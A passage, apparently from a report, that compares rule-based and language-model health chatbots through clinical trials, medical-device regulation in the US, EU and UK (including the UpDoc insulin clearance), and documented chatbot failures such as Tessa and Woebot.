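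It is also unclear whether the layer is a reasoning layer that an auditor could inspect. Limbic's *Our Science* says that the layer processes each message before deciding how to proceed, for example by referring a patient who seems at risk to a human. The layer also gives the language model clinical information and instructions, then screens the reply and can check whether the model followed the instructions. These functions resemble the fixed flows and output checks described earlier, but the page also says that the layer includes "probabilistic machine learning models" trained on large amounts of data. The page mentions no written rules that a clinician could read and no trace of how the layer reached a decision.

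If a trained classifier decides whether a patient is at risk, an auditor might find the decision in the layer's logs but no rule that produced it. The trial is therefore evidence for putting a separate control component around a language model, but not for building that component from symbolic rules.

### Expert scripts and free generation

Therapy chatbots offer a closer test of what human-written material adds. Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, had 15 people with degrees in psychology write branching dialogues to encourage physical activity. The dialogues contained 1,876 utterances on 26 topics. In the first study, 43 adults tried four chatbots:

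- A rule-based chatbot followed the scripts exactly.
- A plain GPT-4o received only the topic and a short description of its role.
- A fine-tuned GPT-4o had been trained on the scripts.
- A prompted GPT-4o received the permitted next steps from the script at every turn and worded its own reply.

| Chatbot | Scripted questions it asked | Empathy (1–5) | Motivation to change (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
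| Rule-based | 98.8% | 2.53 | 2.86 |
| Plain GPT-4o | 12.6% | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 70.2% | 2.94 | 3.00 |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 96.4% | 3.07 | 3.42 |

The prompted version did best. It asked nearly all the experts' questions, and users rated it significantly higher than the rule-based chatbot for empathy, motivation and three other qualities. The fine-tuned version beat the rule-based one only on empathy, so the benefit depended on how the developers used the scripts. The plain model's low score of 12.6% doesn't show that it asked poor questions, because nobody had given it the experts' questions and it may have asked other good ones.

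The 96.4% may be the most useful result for an overseer. When a model has to choose from a script's branches, a reviewer can check each conversation against the script and find any question the model skipped. With training alone, the model skipped about three in ten questions.

In a second study, 21 people used two chatbots for five days each, the rule-based one and either the prompted version or a new design. In the new design, one model first selects the type of reply, which can be a question, advice or a reflection of what the user has said. A second model then paraphrases the experts' text for questions and advice but generates reflections freely, since Sun and colleagues consider those less risky. This design needed only 704 of the scripted utterances, or 37.5%.

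Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions that used GPT-4o, and they describe the lighter design as comparable. With only about ten people using each version, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point on the five-point scale. The decision about what to do next is also far from reliable. In the team's tests on existing therapy transcripts, GPT-4 matched the human label 50.0% of the time on one dataset and 33.6% on another. They reasonably argue that several responses are often suitable.

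The participants in both studies were mostly young, well-educated volunteers, not patients. They rated how the conversation felt, and no clinician judged whether the advice was good.

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, run by Woebot Health, of a self-help program for mood and anxiety. Researchers randomly assigned 160 US adults to a rule-based version of the Woebot chatbot or a version with generative AI. Both offered the same exercises for two weeks. The generative version was a hybrid because a model wrote some of the replies within the same structure, and other programs checked every message and reply.

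| | Rule-based (79 people) | Hybrid (81 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction score | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Described the user's problem correctly | 178 of 258 (69%) | 286 of 292 (98%) |
| Average number of sessions | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Average conversational exchanges | 342 | 267 |

The hybrid was much better at understanding what people had written, judging by users' answers when the chatbot summarised each problem and asked whether it had understood. This improvement did not make users more satisfied. Many could not tell which version they had. In the rule-based group, 34% guessed correctly, compared with 66% in the hybrid group, so about two-thirds of each group probably thought they had the generative version.

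After the trial, staff reviewed all 2,207 generated replies for medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions, and found none. If the replies were independent, the true failure rate could still be up to about 0.14%, by the rule of 3/*n* explained earlier. The staff did find four undesirable replies that broke no guardrail. One told a user who was "hungover" that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

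The clean result covers a narrow set of risks. The company reviewed its own product, and the trial excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a current plan to do so. A reply could pass all four checks and still miss a serious problem. Campellone and colleagues did not recruit enough people to test for differences between the groups. The main model, text-davinci-003, was already dated when the trial began in October 2023.

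### Trials of a single design

Some of the strongest clinical results come from trials that compared one design with usual care or no treatment. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports a Stanford trial in which 16 adults with type 2 diabetes received a voice assistant that adjusted their long-acting insulin, and another 16 received usual care. The assistant ran on an Amazon smart speaker and was entirely rule-based. Its rules came from published guidelines, and each patient's clinician set the starting dose, the target range and the instructions for changing the dose. Every day, patients reported their fasting glucose and recent insulin use, and the assistant told them what dose to take.

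| Over eight weeks | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Reached the glucose target | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average change in fasting glucose | −45.9 mg/dL | +23.0 mg/dL |
| Average dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of mild low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

These are large differences for such a small trial, and the main ones are statistically significant. The most likely explanation, shown in the fourth row, is that the assistant could adjust the dose whenever the readings required it, while patients in usual care mostly had to wait for an appointment, and both groups averaged only 1.3 visits. Nayak and colleagues also credit frequent adjustments and patients' adherence to the protocol. A nurse who telephoned every day and applied the same rules might have done just as well, as might a language model.

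The trial shows that a narrow, fully checkable set of rules can be enough to produce a clinical benefit, but it provides much less evidence about rare harms. Nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but with only 16 people using the assistant, the true risk over eight weeks could still be as high as 17%. The figures for mild episodes came from patients' own logs, and people in usual care may have logged less. Uneven logging could also have exaggerated the difference in reported insulin use, which was 83% of days with the assistant and 50% without it.

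Therabot is a therapy chatbot built on a language model that its developers trained on dialogues selected by experts. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental-health research, describes a 2025 trial of Therabot in 210 US adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to four weeks with Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group.

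The Therabot trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, which is easy to outperform because people who get a new treatment expect to feel better. The Therabot group also received a daily prompt to talk to the chatbot. The trial can't separate the effects of expectation and prompting from those of the conversations' content. It also had no scripted chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether free generation helped. Comparing Therabot's results with those of the insulin assistant can't show this either, because the two treated different conditions and were tested against different alternatives.

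### The missing comparison

To find out what rules contribute, researchers would have to test the same model on the same task with and without them, then measure both harm to patients and how well auditors can explain the errors. The studies that compared designs each did only part of this.

| Study | What differed | Measure of harm | Auditors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tayal and colleagues, with patients | The model and the rules | None | No |
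| Tayal and colleagues, offline | Only the rules | None | No |
| Rollwage and colleagues | A layer that may not consist of rules | Clinicians' ratings | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Scripts, and how the model used them | None | No |
| Campellone and colleagues | Generated text within the same structure | Adverse events and guardrail failures | No |

Noora Health's test of its emergency triage system compared a rule engine with the same model given the rules in its prompt. It did not test whether auditors could explain one system's errors faster or more accurately than the other's.

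A better experiment would compare at least three versions of one current model. The first would answer patients directly, the second would have the clinical rules in its prompt, and the third would extract facts for a rule engine. Without the second version, the experiment could not show whether any advantage of the third came from the engine or from the clinical knowledge in the rules. All three would receive the same conversations, including unclear speech, missing facts and problems that the rules do not cover. Clinicians who did not know which version had produced each reply would rate the harm it could cause.

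For the second part, the researchers would collect wrong decisions from each version, including some whose cause they had planted, such as a misheard reading or a wrong threshold. Auditors would get the records the system normally keeps and try to identify the cause and a change that would prevent the error. The researchers would then make that change and rerun the case. They could record how long each audit took and how often an auditor confidently named the wrong cause. For the first two versions, only some auditors should get the chain of thought, to test whether reading it helps.

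The first part would need to be much larger than the second. If one version gave harmful advice in 2% of conversations and another in 1%, detecting the difference with the usual 80% power would take about 2,300 conversations with each version. If auditors found the right cause 50% of the time with one kind of record and 80% with another, about 40 independent audits with each kind of record would be enough. A hospital or regulator could run the second part on simulated conversations, without putting patients at risk.

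## Getting a health dialogue system through regulation

A company that wants to sell an insulin adviser or a symptom checker usually has to satisfy a regulator first. The work follows roughly the same order in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom:

1. State the intended use, meaning what the product is for and who uses it.
2. Determine whether that use makes the software a medical device.
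3. Find its risk class.
4. Collect the evidence that the class requires.
5. Agree how to handle later changes.
6. Monitor the product in use and report any harm.

The intended use affects every later step. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) quotes the US definition, under which software can be a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. The law excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The same language model could therefore run a recipe assistant, which needs no permission, and an insulin adviser, which does. The trade news site MedTech Dive gives the example of Dexcom, a glucose sensor maker, which in 2024 added a generative AI feature that turns users' data into wellness recommendations. Dexcom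 said the feature did not require an FDA submission.

US law also exempts some software that advises health professionals. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), one of the conditions is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A rule trace could help a product meet this condition. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients, so most of the systems discussed here don't qualify.

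| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the product | The FDA | A "notified body", a certification organisation that a national authority designates | A certification body for higher classes; the medicines regulator, the MHRA, oversees the market |
| Risk classes | I, II and III | I, IIa, IIb and III | I, IIa, IIb and III |
| Usual route for a moderate-risk product | Show that it is equivalent to a device already on the market | Obtain a certificate for the product and the company's quality system | Obtain a British or an accepted EU certificate |
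| Additional requirement | A new submission for significant changes, unless the FDA approved them in advance | The AI Act, for many devices that contain AI | A clinical safety case, for use in the NHS in England |

### UpDoc's clearance

UpDoc is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. The FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025, under the number K253281. According to *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, the app grew out of the Stanford insulin trial described in the previous section.

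The clearance letter from the FDA (2025) comes with a summary that sets out the parts of the product:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Provider portal | The clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets, the method of adjustment and the safety protocols |
| Patient app and Conversation Service | Patients report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by voice, chat or keypad |
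| Clinical Service | Software applies the clinician's plan to these data and computes the insulin instructions |

This is the earlier "extract, then reason" division, and several of UpDoc's rules resemble those in the worked insulin example. Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, one adjustment can raise or lower the dose by at most 20%. If a patient reports a symptom the plan covers, the dose may change or the system may lock. If the plan doesn't cover the symptom, the system always locks and the app tells the patient to seek medical attention.

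The 20% limit applies to each step, so it does not limit the total. Increases can be as little as three days apart, depending on the insulin. Five 20% increases would raise a 20-unit dose to about 50 units in roughly two weeks, unless the clinician had set a lower maximum. The app can lower a dose every day, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. That review would catch the fault found earlier in the example rules, where a single low reading cut the dose three mornings in a row.

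UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. UpDoc's was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator whose users type in their readings or send them from a meter. Both products fall under a regulation for "predictive pulmonary-function value calculators", which was written for lung formulas. The main differences the summary lists are UpDoc's voice and chat entry, its use of symptoms and its locks.

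The company submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests. In the usability tests, patients and clinicians carried out the tasks where a mistake could be dangerous. According to the summary, the company did no clinical testing. That is defensible for the dose calculation, since the clinician chooses the plan and the software only has to follow it. It leaves more doubt about the conversation, because the public documents give no error rate for spoken readings. Nobody outside the company and the FDA can tell how often the system records "sixty-five" as 165. A hospital should ask for the error rate before buying the system.

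### Changes the FDA approved in advance

A US manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets it make listed changes without one, if each change passes tests agreed beforehand. UpDoc's plan covers default settings and clinical definitions, new insulin products, additional dosing features, the user interface, and new ways of entering data. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* says that every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and leave the core clinical decision-making unchanged.

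Even with deterministic logic, a permitted change can alter a patient's dose. One of the listed changes is to the number of glucose readings averaged. Under the example rules from earlier, a patient on 20 units whose last three readings are 110, 125 and 150 has a mean of 128.3, so the dose stays the same. Averaging only the last two readings would give a mean of 137.5 and raise the dose to 22 units. UpDoc's plan requires clinical experts to review such changes, and they could use a solver or rerun past cases to see which patients would be affected.

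The plan also requires every automated test to pass, and data from a new source to match manually entered values exactly. A developer can verify an exact match for a meter that transmits whole numbers by testing every possible value. But the list of possible new inputs also includes voice commands, which a developer can test only on a sample of recordings, and no sample can prove that the error rate is zero.

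The listed changes do not include replacing one language model with another. If UpDoc relies on a model that its vendor retires, the company would have to decide under its ordinary procedures whether the replacement needs a new submission.

### Does the cleared device contain a language model?

On June 25, 2026, UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared what the company calls the first medical software with a patient-facing large language model. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, repeats the claim as fact in its headline. The FDA's public documents on the clearance (K253281) do not name any language model. In September 2026, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI.

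These statements are compatible if the FDA regards UpDoc as a dose calculator and its conversation as a way of entering data, whatever software runs the conversation. Alternatively, the cleared version may contain no generative model. Innolitics points to 2024 press reports that UpDoc's technology used several language models, including GPT-4, but these reports predate the clearance by almost two years. In June the consultancy also wondered whether the announcement concerned a second, unpublished clearance. If so, the spokesperson's statement would be hard to reconcile with that clearance too.

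The public record does not settle the question, but UpDoc's clearance shows that the FDA will clear a product in which patients talk to software and a fixed protocol sets the dose. The clearance is not a precedent for a language model that chooses the dose. Innolitics thinks UpDoc's narrow design is probably why it could use the 510(k) route at all. A new type of device with no suitable predicate has to take the longer De Novo route.

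### The FDA's two axes of risk

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The FDA's web page for the paper states that it is not guidance, changes no policy and does not set out what evidence manufacturers should submit. The page also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

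The paper proposes rating each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, ranging from giving information that does not direct the user, to giving information that does, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The second is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's examples of how risk varies. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk. Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin, or on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit, carries much more, even though it too is only information. An autonomous system that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower in risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

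Adding "talk to your doctor" to a dialogue system's directive answer does not make it less directive. A conversation may begin with general information and drift into instructions, so testers should follow it over many turns. Missing an emergency is a failure, and so is sending everybody to the emergency department.

### Ten benchmarks and five kinds of clinical confirmation

The FDA is considering tests modelled loosely on how doctors qualify, with examinations followed by supervised practice. The examinations would be benchmarks run without patients. The paper lists ten areas, and a manufacturer would use the ones that suit its product. The right-hand column below adds the part of a hybrid system that each test would mainly exercise.

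| Area | Examples of what testers would look for | Part of a hybrid system |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Slow escalation, false reassurance, too many alarms | Extraction and escalation rules |
| Staying within scope | Manipulative prompts, gradual drift, needless refusals | Router and guardrails |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence, failure to defer to a clinician | Rules for missing facts |
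| Clinical knowledge | Outdated guidelines, missed drug interactions | Written rules |
| Gathering information | Missing questions, settling too early on a diagnosis | Dialogue manager |
| Calculation | Wrong doses, wrong units, implausible values | Rule engine and extraction |
| Communication | Difficult wording, coercive language | Templates or the model that words the reply |
| Robustness | Different results after a rewording or a repeated run | Extraction |
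| Performance across groups | More errors with some accents or dialects | Speech recogniser and extraction |
| Acting through tools | Unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps without a human check | Checks on actions |

A rule engine would do well at calculation and clinical knowledge, as long as its rules are current. It would not help much with robustness or performance across groups, because a hybrid depends for these on the same kind of neural model as an end-to-end system.

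Benchmarks cannot show how a device performs with real users, so the FDA suggests five kinds of clinical confirmation, in order of increasing rigour:

1. The manufacturer runs the device on inputs from past patients.
2. The device runs alongside live care, but nobody acts on its output.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases.
5. Researchers run a prospective study, perhaps a randomised trial.

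Not every device would need to run silently alongside live care, but doing so would be especially informative for the insulin assistant, because staff could compare each stored reading with the patient's meter before any dose depended on it.

What a device should be compared with in testing is still an open question. The law firm WSGR notes that the FDA asks whether testers should sometimes compare a device with what patients would face without it, such as a long wait for a specialist. Under that test, whether a mediocre system passes could depend on how many doctors there are in the place where it is tested.

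### Credit for architecture or for tested behaviour?

Under the approach in its discussion paper, the FDA would evaluate the final device and not the foundation model or any other "isolated subcomponent" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The developer of a hybrid system would like some credit for the fact that the language model cannot choose the dose, but this approach mainly gives credit for how the device behaves. A proof that the dose never rises after a low reading would not establish the competence of the whole device, because it concerns only one component.

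Testing the whole device is reasonable, since a misheard reading can lead to the wrong dose even when the rules have been proved correct. But sampled tests of the whole device can't replace that proof. The FDA is turning to benchmarks because generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the agency's usual testing. This reason doesn't apply to a rule engine that receives three numbers and a yes or no. The best submission for a hybrid would include complete tests of the engine, sampled tests of the extraction, and benchmarks for the two together.

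Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, the tests that device makers already perform. She also criticises the FDA for not discussing how developers should write the design requirements that determine the pass marks. Explicit rules make those requirements easier to write, since "no increase after a low reading" is both a design requirement and a pass mark.

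Architecture matters more in other parts of the regulatory system. A function that acts under a clinician's supervision ranks as less risky than one that acts alone. UpDoc's change plan depends on deterministic dosing, and it is hard to see how a developer could promise that retraining an end-to-end model would leave its clinical decision-making unchanged.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks the FDA to give more weight to safeguards by considering the whole path from an output to a clinical action, including any review by a qualified person. It objects to treating a function as riskier merely because patients use it. The FDA worries that patients are less able to judge an answer, and Afolabi and colleagues' comparison of laypeople with physicians supports that concern. The Chamber has a stronger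 argument when it says that the line between directive and non-directive information needs clear criteria and worked examples, because without them two manufacturers could classify the same product differently.

The Chamber also prefers tests of specific tasks to a general finding of "competency", which might suggest that a device has human-like abilities. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

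Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists what the FDA has left undecided, including which functions count as devices, how much evidence each level of risk requires, and how the two axes relate to Classes I to III. The law firm expects formal policy could take months or years. By then the FDA will have read more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

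### Less evidence before launch, more monitoring after it

The paper's most contested idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any change of model, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for a gradual decline in performance.

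Innolitics strongly favours trading premarket testing for monitoring after launch. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one group of people, months before launch, whereas monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy whose clients would save money under such a policy, but its argument has some force for hosted language models, which can change after the study ends.

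However, monitoring finds a failure only after patients have met it, and it can be slow. If about ten of a system's 10,000 monthly conversations go badly and clinicians review 300, they have about a one-in-four chance of seeing a bad one in the first month. The trade therefore suits products whose errors are mild and reversible, which excludes an insulin adviser. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but, in her firm's experience, has been reluctant to make them.

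People also disagree about who should do the monitoring. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their products. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but do not always do so. MedTech Dive also reported that the device makers' association AdvaMed, in comments on an earlier FDA request, opposed universal monitoring rules and preferred a risk-based approach built on existing quality systems.

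Monitoring is harder when another company supplies the model. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect a vendor's changes, and suggests that vendors could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for the agency to consult. Innolitics reports that the FDA would like this to include training data, known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. Voluntary filing will help only if vendors benefit from it, and the FDA acknowledges that they have little incentive to disclose.

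The FDA's TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) already lets companies operate with less evidence beforehand. Companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. One participant is Limbic, whose voice agent gives cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

A regulator could also loosen supervision in stages. If an AI system were allowed to prescribe acne creams from a short list, a physician might approve each prescription for the first 50 patients, review those for the next 250 after they were issued, and then check a weekly sample. Doctors could then stop a bad prescription while the system was least familiar. Even after 300 decisions without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1%, which may be tolerable for acne cream but would not be for insulin.

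### Scripts do not make authorisation easy

Despite UpDoc's clearance, fixed rules do not guarantee that a system will pass, as the record in mental health shows. For a meeting of outside advisers on November 6, 2025, the FDA reported that it had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, none of them for mental health. It had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices, all without AI. Tens of thousands of mental-health apps were on sale at the time, most of them as wellness products that the agency does not review.

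At the meeting, the FDA's advisers considered chatbots that use generative AI to diagnose or treat psychiatric conditions. The FDA's list of risks includes invented or biased content, missing medical information, patients who get worse while using the device, and clinicians who do not know how to oversee it. The agency asked the advisers to consider both clinician-supervised and fully autonomous products. Some experts were more worried about products outside the FDA's authority. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to MedTech Dive.

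Woebot, the therapy chatbot that relied mainly on scripts, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation. She also said the agency had not yet worked out how to regulate language models, which the company wanted to use. The closure is therefore only partial evidence of how hard it is to get a scripted system authorised, and the company may also have had commercial reasons that it did not emphasise.

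UpDoc had to show that its software follows a treatment plan a clinician has already chosen, for a drug known to work, whereas a therapy chatbot has to show that the conversations themselves make people better. That generally takes a clinical trial. A script makes it easy for a manufacturer to establish what the chatbot will say to a depressed patient, but it isn't evidence that the conversations help.

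### Certification in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) classifies most health dialogue systems under its Rule 11. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into a class according to the harm those decisions could cause:

| Possible harm | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Serious deterioration or a surgical intervention | IIb |
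| Less serious harm | IIa |

Rule 11 does not mention architecture, so a scripted insulin adviser and an end-to-end model with the same intended use belong in the same class. That class would be at least IIb, and a notified body could argue for III because severe low blood sugar can be fatal. In the US, UpDoc is in Class II, the middle of three classes. Infermedica's triage modules, which run on a probabilistic engine, have a Class IIb certificate. The certificate covers the named modules, so a hospital should check whether it includes any language model the company later adds in front of them.

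Architecture matters more under IEC 62304, an engineering standard that manufacturers use in Europe and UpDoc used for its tests. It covers how to plan, build, test and maintain medical software, and requires more documentation for parts that could cause more harm. Its safety classes run from A (no injury is possible) to C (death or serious injury is possible). A developer can put different parts in different classes if they are properly separated, so the screen colours in an insulin app can need less documentation than the dose calculation.

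For insulin, a language model that only collects data should not be put in a lower safety class than the rules, because a wrong reading can cause the same harm as a wrong rule. A model from an outside vendor also counts as software of unknown provenance, so the standard requires the manufacturer to identify the version, state what it needs from the software and assess the software's known faults. These requirements are hard to meet with a hosted model that may change without notice.

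Many of these products also come under the EU's AI Act. A medical device that is or contains an AI system counts as high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body to assess it. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to include programs that only carry out rules defined by people, although it can include expert systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. A simple scripted chatbot may therefore fall outside the Act, but adding neural extraction, such as a language model to understand patients better, brings it under the Act and could create a second set of legal duties in addition to those under the MDR.

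One of these duties is logging. High-risk systems must automatically record events that help to identify risks, monitor the product after sale and follow its operation. Manufacturers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require longer. The Act does not require a rule trace, and a log could comply without the extracted facts or the rules that applied. Logs kept for only six months may also be gone when a patient complains two years after a conversation. A developer who wants to answer the four audit questions should store more information for longer, within the limits of privacy law.

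The Act also has a counterpart to the US change plan. If the manufacturer specifies a change at the first assessment, making that change later is not a substantial modification and does not require a new assessment under the Act. The MDR's rules on significant changes still apply.

Both laws have been under revision. The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed changes to the MDR that would revise Rule 11 and remove medical devices from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. Manufacturers should check the text of both laws in force before planning a launch.

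### The UK and clinical safety cases

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. The British system for classifying devices is based on older EU directives, which put much stand-alone software in Class I, where manufacturers certify their own products. The MHRA has announced plans to move more software into higher classes. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and British officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI at a conference in October 2026.

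Besides a certificate, health software used in the NHS in England must meet two safety standards, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that puts it into use. Each requires a hazard log, a clinical safety case, and a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. A hospital that uses the software needs its own safety case, so it has to consider local facts that the manufacturer cannot know, such as who answers alerts at night.

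For the hazard "a patient with low blood sugar is told to take more insulin", part of the manufacturer's safety case might look like this:

| Cause | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A rule raises the dose after a low reading | The "Low reading" rule comes first | A solver's proof, repeated after every edit |
| The recogniser mishears a reading | Readings come from the meter, or the app reads them back | Error rates from test calls, by accent and age group |
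| The reply states the wrong dose | The sentence with the dose is locked | A test of the template |
| Nobody acts on an alert | A second alert goes to another clinician | A drill at each hospital |

An end-to-end system would have the same hazard, but the first three causes would share one row, and the evidence would be a sample of conversations. If a patient received the wrong dose, the safety officer could not tell which control had failed. In the hybrid's table, a proof supports the first row and a complete test supports the third. The second row is easy to identify as the weak point because it depends on error rates that the manufacturer has to measure and the hospital has to keep checking with its own patients.

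## Failures seen in use and how to detect them

A safety case sets out what might go wrong, but some failures appear only once people use the system. Journalists, outside researchers and users with screenshots uncovered several of the best-known failures. The system's owner could often have found the problem earlier with an ordinary log or a short list of test messages for the faulty component.

### Messages that the script did not expect

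Tessa was a chatbot that delivered an eight-session course to help prevent eating disorders in women at risk. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, reviewed up to 52,129 messages that 2,409 people sent to its early, mostly scripted version.

Tessa's script followed many open questions with fixed praise, which fit only if the user had given a suitable answer. When Tessa asked what made users feel good about themselves, one user replied that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user gave "Don't eat" as a goal for healthy eating, and Tessa suggested a pat on the back.

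The team found these replies by reading transcripts every month. They could have found many of them before launch by answering each of the script's questions with a refusal or an expression of self-hatred. They replaced most of the praise with neutral wording, so Tessa would now thank the second user for thinking about the question. That reply no longer praises the user for not eating, but it still doesn't address a possible sign of illness, and a reviewer is less likely to notice this omission than misplaced praise.

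Tessa also raised false alarms. One user wrote that negative talk about their body was "only hurting myself", which triggered the crisis module's question about suicidal thoughts. The conversation then looped until the user gave up. The team left the module on in case it caught a real crisis. Logging the phrase that triggers each alarm lets a reviewer recognise false ones quickly.

Another fault, introduced when the team added a reminder for users in January 2020, prevented some people from unsubscribing. Rerunning a few old conversations after the edit, including one that ends in "STOP", would have revealed the fault before it affected any users.

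### Missed disclosures of abuse

*2.3.1 Safety*, an online overview of safety in digital mental health, recounts a 2018 test in which the BBC reporter Geoff White sent Woebot and Wysa messages that a child in danger might send. Neither app told the apparent victim to seek emergency help. When White wrote as a 12-year-old who was being forced to have sex, Woebot replied that this showed "how much you care about connection". A reworded message got a reply about adjusting anxiety to a healthy level. The apps also missed signs of eating disorders and drug use.

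An NHS trust in London was recommending Wysa for children at the time and had reportedly tested it with staff and young people. After the BBC's report, the trust promised more tests. Woebot's makers updated the software and added a check that users were over 18. Wysa's makers promised an update but defended promoting the app to teenagers.

Woebot's reply suggests that it classified the message as an ordinary worry about a relationship. A log of the program's conversation path would show such a mistake. Adding the BBC's exact sentences to a keyword list would correct the replies to those sentences only. Before launch, child-protection workers could write a few hundred disclosures in the words children use, and the developer could check that every one leads to a referral.

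### Missing and outdated rules

Sometimes a rule-based system has no rule for a patient's complaint. Önler, Serin and Caglar (2026), in *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application*, tested a tablet app in a Turkish emergency department. Its fixed rules covered 11 complaints and drew on the Manchester Triage System, a widely used five-level urgency scale. Of the 3,244 people who registered, 970 (29.9%) had to choose "Other", about a third of them for muscle, joint or limb problems. A daily count of "Other" selections would have revealed the gap in the first week.

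For the other 2,274 patients, the app's rating was less urgent than the clinician's in 6.3% and more urgent in 51.1%. The app classed 1,902 patients as urgent, while the clinicians classed 1,238 as urgent. If the department had acted on the app's ratings, its urgent queue would have grown by more than half, and patients who really were urgent would have waited longer. The clinicians' ratings were single assessments, so some of the disagreements may have been due to clinicians' mistakes.

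The published rules contain one likely cause. For painful complaints without other warning signs, the app shows a pain scale from 0 to 10, preset to 5, which counts as urgent. A patient can confirm this score without moving the scale. Counting how many patients left it at 5 would show how much this default contributed.

An outdated rule is harder to notice because it still runs and leaves a normal trace. If each rule is stored with the date of its guideline and a review date, a program can list the rules that are overdue for review.

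### How Tessa came to give diet advice

The best-documented failure of a hybrid system began with Tessa, a scripted chatbot. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had funded the researchers who built it. Cass, a company formerly named X2AI, ran it for NEDA free of charge. The dates below come mainly from Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) and The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023).

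| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | NEDA offers Tessa to website visitors at risk of an eating disorder |
| Later in 2022 | Cass adds a feature that generates answers to users' questions |
| October 2022 | NEDA passes on a complaint that Tessa told someone to avoid "unhealthy" foods |
| Early 2023 | According to Cass, NEDA reports a generated answer that broke its guidelines |
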